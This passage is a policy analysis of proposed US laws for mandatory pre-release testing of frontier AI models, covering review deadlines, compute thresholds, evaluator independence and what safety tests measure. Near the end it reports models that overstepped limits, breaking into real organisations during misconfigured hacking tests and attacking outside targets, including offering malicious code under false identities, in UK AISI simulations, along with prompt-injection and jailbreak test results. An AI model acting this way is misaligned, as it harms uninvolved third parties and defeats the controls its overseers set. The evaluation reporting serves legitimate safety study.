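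This gives whoever controls the reviewer's budget great influence over the rule. If the law deemed models approved when the reviewer missed its deadline, a government that disliked mandatory testing could cut the reviewer's funding and let models through without a completed review. If the law required a completed review, the same cut would delay every covered model. An early House draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan, who thought scarce experts would be harder to afford than computing power. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

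Khan suggested replacing automatic permission with either enough funding for the agency's workload or a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Legislators could require a written reason for the extension, tied to a particular test. The virus result on day 29 would justify more time, but a shortage of testers would not. An overstretched agency might then flag minor results to gain time, so the law would still need a final date.

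Federal law could also create a gap by displacing state rules too early. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a complete federal framework is in place. Khan warned that if the override came before CAISI had working test methods, neither level of government would have effective rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has this problem because it does not delay the override of state requirements, even though large developers would not have to publish their safety frameworks until a year after enactment and the private assessments could start later still.

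### An agency or a judge

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow the government to stop a model, but they differ on whether the developer or the government must wait while a dispute is resolved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before hearing the developer's case. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but may appoint the hearing officer. Before a final order, courts may review the case only on constitutional grounds.

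The developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales because of the Secretary's preliminary view. One provisional and one final order could together keep the model off the market for 135 days. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge would decide only whether the order was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best decision. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

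Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to order the model off the market. An ambiguous result such as the one on day 29 would probably not be enough, and the public would be exposed to the model while the department gathered evidence. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but would have to rely on rival experts to interpret the tests. Even a few days could be too long for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once it is released.

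Requiring a judge's consent offers better protection against an official who wants to punish a company or help its rival. Anthropic has reason to worry about that. According to CNA, the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's draft would forbid every other part of the government to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary's emergency power as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which leaves room for officials to restrict one on other grounds.

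Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It does seem weaker in emergencies, because the FRONTIER Act would stop a dangerous model sooner, but Anthropic's draft would make a mistaken or politically motivated order less likely. Legislators could combine the two by letting the Secretary act alone for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

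### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to two House committees on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no further action as of September. Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November, so the House may never vote on the July text. The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer said that the next Congress could start with national security and critical infrastructure.

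Democratic control of both chambers will make hearings and votes on mandatory testing more likely, but Trump can still veto a bill. His June executive order expressly rules out using its voluntary framework to impose licensing or preclearance, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces". A licensing requirement therefore has little chance of becoming law before 2029 unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override a veto.

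A compulsory review with a short deadline has better prospects. OpenAI has asked for one, and large developers would gain a single federal rule in place of several state laws. Deadlines for government reviews also appeal to both parties. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reported that 46 House Democrats joined most Republicans on 1 December to pass an energy bill that sets time limits for federal environmental reviews. Trump has promised to sign it. If Congress sets similar time limits for AI reviews, the strength of the test will depend heavily on the reviewer's annual budget.

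## Which models would have to be tested

The more models the law covers, the less of its budget a reviewer can spend on each. Legislators have tried to identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used in training, the size of the company, and what the model can do in a test. Most proposals combine the first two. The definition matters most where the duties are heaviest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models, so its definition would decide which companies need the government's permission to release anything.

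### Two lines, a factor of ten apart

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though developers can argue that their model is an exception. The threshold is 10^26 in the main American texts, including California's S.B. 53, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold as deliberately high. Anthropic's June framework uses the European figure but adds a test of company size, according to Quartz.

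In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two lines, so the lower line would have covered roughly six times as many models. Epoch has to estimate most of these compute totals, and its list of three leaves out Mythos, the model that did most to revive the debate about testing. The true number of models above 10^26 is probably larger, because some developers keep their figures secret.

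### Working out training compute

A common rule of thumb gives the computation for a model's main training run:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The parameters are, in effect, the model's weights. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula then counts only the parameters used.

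A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be close to the size of Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta released in 2024. The formula gives its training compute as 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the European threshold and well below the American one.

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model in the example learned from 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts, this stage would add 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 10^26. The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that relied on the formula alone could unknowingly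 break the law.

Training thresholds don't count the computation used when someone runs the model. Models can often solve harder problems when they reason at length or make many attempts, so a user who pays for that extra computation may get more dangerous help from a model below the threshold than an ordinary customer gets from one above it.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, is harder still to capture. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the answers takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the small model takes about 5 × 10^22. The EU's Act counts the computation used to generate training data, but the total is still less than a tenth of its threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may come close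 on the tasks the answers cover.

New York's legislators tried to close this gap in an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation. CSIS pointed out that developers might find ways other than distillation to make small models powerful, and that the rule wouldn't have covered those models. The final Act doesn't mention distillation.

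### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold can become both too strict and too lax. As developers buy more chips, ordinary models cross it, and the reviewer spends its time on models that nobody fears anymore. CSIS suggested that if models trained with 10^26 FLOP go for months without a serious incident, the frontier could move to 10^27. But as training methods improve, dangerous abilities can also appear in models below the threshold.

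To calculate the second effect, suppose efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP will then take 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and after about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold. An ability that first appeared in December 2026 just above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be available at the European threshold of 10^25 by early 2029 at the slower rate, or by spring 2028 at the faster one.

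Nobody knows exactly how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this computation had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months allows anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so a tenfold reduction could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

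Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones, which is a reason to expect slower progress below the threshold. Another limitation is that Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to how well they can plan a cyberattack. The calculation is best treated as a warning that a threshold may need revising within a year or two.

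A threshold of 10^26 operations could still be useful as it aged. The first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability would have to test for it, and officials would then have a year or more to prepare before developers below the threshold caught up. Those later developers could still release similar models untested.

### Size of the developer

The compute line already exempts most small companies. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, and training one with 10^25 would cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the second but rarely the first, so a separate exemption for small developers is more necessary if the line is set at 10^25.

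These exemptions differ from law to law. In California, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). The FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers, based on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. For a "very large" developer, which must hire the private assessor, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Subsidiaries and other affiliates count towards the totals, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

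Because the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, a company with nothing on sale could spend $10 billion on a single model and still count as a small developer, with only the basic duties, until it found customers. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering any company that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explained.

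Some measures of size cannot be used before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That definition suits a bill meant to let officials shut down systems already in use. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so a pre-release testing law with the same definition would cover nothing.

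Exempting small developers spares them a cost that burdens them most, but the exemption isn't based on how dangerous their models are. A revenue test also exempts the companies that, in Shavell's model, have the least to fear from lawsuits, so neither testing rules nor lawsuits give them much reason to be careful. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar worry in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier California bill. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

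### Measuring the danger directly

In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump told officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability within 60 days, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies.

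A definition of this kind depends on a model's dangerous abilities, so it would cover a small distilled model that turned out to be good at hacking and leave out a huge one that was not. It also wouldn't become outdated as training became more efficient. But it covers only the dangers that the test measures, so a model that was poor at hacking and very good at virology would fall outside the order's definition.

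The larger difficulty is that someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer can ask for a test. A mandatory scheme would have to either screen every new model, including thousands that pose no risk, or trust developers to report the dangerous ones, and a developer that expected a bad result would have a reason not to test its model. Because the American test is classified, a company without access to it can't run it and may not learn until late in development that the law covers its model.

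A law could use computation as a simple first filter and a short capability test as a second. For example, every model above 10^25 FLOP might take the short test, and only those with worrying results would go on to a full review. By Epoch's count, the reviewer would have had about eighteen models to screen instead of three, a modest burden if each screening took a few days. Models below the threshold would still go untested unless officials could also select them individually. The European Commission can do this under its own rules, after considering factors such as a model's abilities and number of users.

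### When a modified model counts as new

Developers change their models often, and even a small change may create a danger. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, where that change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Act's examples are publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature.

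The definition is circular, since a developer may have to assess the risk to learn whether the change calls for an assessment. It also focuses on deployment. Read literally, it might not cover another month of training that greatly improves a model's knowledge of viruses, if the developer then offers the model through the same chatbot as before. Yet the bill's provision on counting training FLOP refers to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

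An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would let each developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and would require it to explain in its safety plan how it decides. This would let the rule fit very different products, but a company could set a threshold so high that few updates would meet it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, that means 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the prices assumed earlier. Almost nobody who adapts a model spends that much. The threshold exempts small firms that customise a model for their own trade, but removing a model's safeguards also costs far less than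 $17 million. The original developer's later versions count as the same model, and the developer must keep its assessment of their risks up to date.

The definition of "substantial modification" matters most in practice where a modified model must wait for another review, as it would under the American AI Security Act. If the definition covered every significant update, a developer that updated its model monthly would nearly always have a 30-day review pending. Even a repair to a faulty safeguard might have to wait. A narrower definition could exempt changes that only restrict what a model will do, but it would also need to cover small improvements that add up to a large one, as Anthropic's former policy did with its six-month trigger.

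### Who may move the line

In the comparison below, a dash means that the proposal has no such test or that its published description leaves the point open.

| Law or proposal | Training threshold | Company size | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | – | European Commission, up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 FLOP | Higher tiers by revenue and spending | Commerce Department, upwards only |
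| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 10^26 FLOP | – | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves |
| California S.B. 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | State legislature |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | – |
| June 2026 executive order | None; classified cyber test | – | Federal officials |

The FRONTIER Act's rule is the oddest. It tells a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set thresholds that cover models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the official raise it. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years. Over two years, a threefold annual improvement in efficiency would cut the computation needed for a given ability to a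 ninth, and a sixfold one to a thirty-sixth. If small models below the threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Trahan's revision may change this, although its text had not appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The restriction does protect start-ups from an official who wants to extend her authority to companies Congress never meant to regulate. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides that protection while still allowing a lower threshold, because Congress must approve any new definition by joint resolution. But a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, so the threshold could stay the same for years after the evidence had changed. California's legislators considered a similar compromise in an early version of S.B. 53, CSIS noted. If the attorney general had concluded that smaller developers posed a substantial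 catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal, but could not have covered them without a new law. The legislators later dropped this provision.

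## Who runs the tests

Legislators can assign the testing to a civilian government institute, a security agency, a licensed private evaluator, or the developer under official supervision. Most proposals mix these arrangements. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, private assessors examine the largest developers, but only the Commerce Secretary can order a model stopped.

| | Civilian institute | Security agency | Licensed private evaluator | Supervised developer |
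|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | By agreement now, by law under a mandate | By agreement now, by law under a mandate | By contract, unless a law guarantees it | Complete |
| Expertise | AI testing; other agencies supply weapons knowledge | Hacking and foreign attackers | AI testing, often in one specialism | Knows its own model best |
| Independence | Strong from developers, weaker from politicians | Strong from developers, but it has its own uses for hacking tools | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Little |
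| Security clearance | Needed for part of the work | Standard | Possible, but slow to get | A few staff at most |
| Payment | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, sometimes donors | Developer |
| Accountability | Legislature and, if it publishes, the public | Mostly closed oversight | Licensing body and courts | Regulator and courts |

### What CAISI and UK AISI can do now

CAISI is the obvious candidate to run the tests in the United States. It has the technical skill and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, its agreements allow classified testing, and specialists from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

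CAISI's authority is much weaker. Neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported. The administration then stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

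By November CAISI had no permanent director and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money. But a mandatory test could decide whether a company may sell its main product, and a president who can dismiss the center's director within a week has a good deal of influence over the result.

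Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal basis. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not by itself protect the director's job.

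Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for 2026, and half of a two-year federal loan brought its funding for the year to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News reported that its budget was eight times as large, apparently because it left out the loan. UK AISI has no power to regulate either, but its results are more visible. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this comparison may be unfair to it.

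### How many reviews at once

The average number of reviews under way at any time depends on how many models arrive and how long each one takes:

*reviews under way = releases per year × days per review ÷ 365*

If the law covered 40 releases a year and each review took 30 days, an average of about 3.3 reviews would be under way at any time. If it also covered modified versions and the total rose to 200, the average would be about 16.4.

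If each review occupies ten technical staff, the smaller caseload would need 33 people, who would cost about $11.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate. The larger caseload would need 164 people and cost $57.5 million. The $20 million in the House bill would cover only the smaller one. Even 40 reviews a year would be about twice CAISI's pace since its first agreements with developers in 2024.

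Some periods would also be busier than the average. If releases came at random, an agency with the smaller caseload would have more than four reviews open at once about a quarter of the time, and more than six about 5% of the time. Developers often time a launch to answer a rival's, so the real peaks would probably be higher. An agency with a statutory time limit has to staff for those peaks or let some reviews lapse.

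Testers also need time to build their tests. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. A minimal version of the center would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the president requested for 2027. Neither estimate includes compulsory review of every frontier release, so a mandate could cost more.

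*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a larger center with its own high-security computing. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Security matters because a tester may hold a dangerous model without its safeguards, which would make it a target for thieves.

### A security agency

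The National Security Agency (NSA) already administers the classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Warner and Gottheimer-Lawler bills would also send models to the NSA.

NSA staff hold clearances and know how foreign governments attack computer networks. A civilian tester may lack the secret information needed to judge how much a model's answer would help an attacker. But the NSA's expertise is in electronic spying and computer security, so it would have to bring in other agencies, as CAISI does, to test for help with biological or nuclear weapons. The Institute for Progress expected CAISI to develop such tests with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security.

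The NSA could also use the abilities it would be testing. It breaks into foreign networks, and it sometimes keeps software flaws secret so that it can exploit them. According to press reports, it used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA might want to keep the most useful flaws a model finds secret, even though the developer and the owners of the vulnerable software need to know about them.

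Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer whose model does badly on a classified test may never see the questions, and outside scientists cannot check the method.

Britain has tried to get the benefits of both arrangements. UK AISI is a civilian body, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director. It can therefore draw on secret knowledge and still publish much of its work, as it did with the Mythos results.

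### Private evaluators and state audit laws

Several private groups already specialise in frontier models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims from its developer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing AI companies. AVERI does not test models itself.

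An evaluator tests the model, while an auditor usually checks whether the company followed its own procedures and reported its results honestly. A company with a dangerous model could pass an audit by following weak procedures.

Private groups can hire more freely than the government, whose ordinary pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025, far less than a leading AI researcher can earn at a developer. But private groups have no right to access a model. The developer decides who gets access, for how long, and whether to switch off the safeguards, and it can choose a more agreeable tester next time.

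A law could guarantee that evaluators who meet a public standard get access to models. A draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have CAISI license and supervise private "independent verification organizations", Transformer reported. Every frontier developer would have to retain one but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISI would need fewer staff to supervise evaluators than to test every model itself, but they would still need enough skill to recognise a poor test.

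The states have moved faster. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. An annual audit can expose a company that neglects its tests, but it isn't a condition of releasing a model. A developer that brings out a new model every few months could launch and replace several between audits.

California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The early text of A.B. 1405, a 2025 bill, set up a public register of auditors, let anyone report auditor misconduct to a state agency, and restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. S.B. 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the state's attorney general designate private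 bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have weakened the combination of testing and liability that Shavell's model supports.

### When the tested company pays

If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator risks losing a customer whenever it reports unfavorable results. Some evaluators avoid this problem by relying on donations. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it still depends on them for access. Donors are unlikely to pay for 200 reviews a year, so a mandatory system would need money from taxpayers or the industry.

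The usual arrangement has failed badly in European medical device regulation. Manufacturers choose and pay the private companies, called notified bodies, that certify their high-risk devices. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the French breast-implant maker PIP, which for years filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never tested an implant or examined the business records that could have revealed the substitution. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had PIP implants.

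The rules at the time required little more. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but did have to act on evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A 2017 EU regulation now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years and closer supervision of notified bodies. Too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter rules to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed some deadlines until 2028 to keep existing devices on sale.

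A developer could deceive an AI evaluator in a similar way. It might submit a version with strong safeguards, then weaken them after the test because customers complained about refusals. The evaluator could run the equivalent of a surprise inspection by testing the model through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the developer.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Each factory usually hired its own auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund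 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the central fund. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to plan an attack. Still, an AI law could require all the same measures. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the evaluator, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, the regulator might struggle to find one that had not recently worked for the developer.

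### Leaving the tests to the developer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most of the work to developers. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check its controls, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord is one page long and, as Crowell & Moring noted, says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could lead to antitrust claims.

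On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

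Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the Accord. Without an official who compares results across companies, developers can't be sure that their rivals are equally careful. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

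Aviation has a much more developed version of this arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees who approve designs and documents on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays them, and the FAA supervises the unit and can keep any task for itself. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would prove that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

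The delegated work included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn how much the software's role had grown. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

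Some of the people who were supposed to act for the FAA at Boeing faced commercial pressure. In a 2016 internal survey, which House investigators later published, 39% of them reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them, and the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The law forbids managers to interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of certain critical features. The conflict of interest remains, since an expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers still had opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

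A frontier developer's staff will usually know a model better than any outsider, so a regulator will need their tests whatever the law requires. The regulator must then decide which results to check itself, and the 737 MAX shows how much depends on deciding well. The FAA got this wrong despite having more than a thousand certification staff and decades of accident records. CAISI has far fewer staff and no comparable history to learn from. Late changes like the one to MCAS are also routine in AI, where a developer may keep training a model or connect it to new tools in the last weeks before launch. A supervised developer should at least have to report such changes while the review is open.

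### Accidents during the tests

An independent, well-paid evaluator can still lose control of a test, and so can a developer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured hacking tests, some as far back as April. Irregular, an AI security contractor, had helped to run some of the 2026 tests in which models reached real companies. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

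A hacking test gives a model a target and tells it to attack. If the testers mistakenly leave an internet connection open, the model can reach companies that never agreed to take part. If each review had a 1% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 33% with 40 independent reviews and about 87% with 200. Nobody knows the true rate, and better isolation could make it much lower.

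Most debate about evaluators concerns their independence and knowledge of AI, but a licence could also set conditions for safe testing. It could require someone outside the testing team to check that the model is isolated before each test, and someone with the power to stop the model to watch it throughout. The evaluator could also have to warn affected companies of an accident immediately and carry insurance for the damage. Government testers would need the same rules, especially since they would handle models with their safeguards removed. A regulator could suspend a licensed evaluator after an accident, whereas an unlicensed contractor can keep testing as long as developers are willing to hire it.

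## What tests can show and what counts as passing

Testers can check whether a model can do something dangerous, whether its safeguards stop users from getting help with it, and whether the model behaves as intended when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. The same model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it may be able to carry out a cyberattack, refuse almost everyone who asks for one, and still break into a computer without being asked during an ordinary task. A law that requires a model to pass a safety test has to specify which of these it covers and what result counts as passing.

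### Ability, safeguards and behaviour

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through all three kinds of test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, gives the results.

Testers measure a model's ability by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes, usually with its filters switched off. The contractor Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers could use the model to threaten real systems, but reported no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. OpenAI's experts let Astra work for longer on other targets. After 29 hours it broke into a web browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and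 12 hours later it broke into the official version. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. From Irregular's tests alone, a regulator might have thought well-defended software was safe from Astra.

Testers measure safeguards by attacking them. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. That figure is of little use without the number of attempts, because a patient attacker can make many more than 15. Some testers instead report how long it takes to get past the safeguards. UK AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for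 dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Testers measure behaviour by putting the model in a tempting situation and watching what it does. UK AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it used false identities to offer malicious code to an outside software project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

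OpenAI's own tests showed Astra respecting limits much better than Sol. In one test, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in its simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right because they concern different situations. A regulator wanting a single score for good behaviour would have to decide which situations count.

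### Why a low score does not prove that a model is safe

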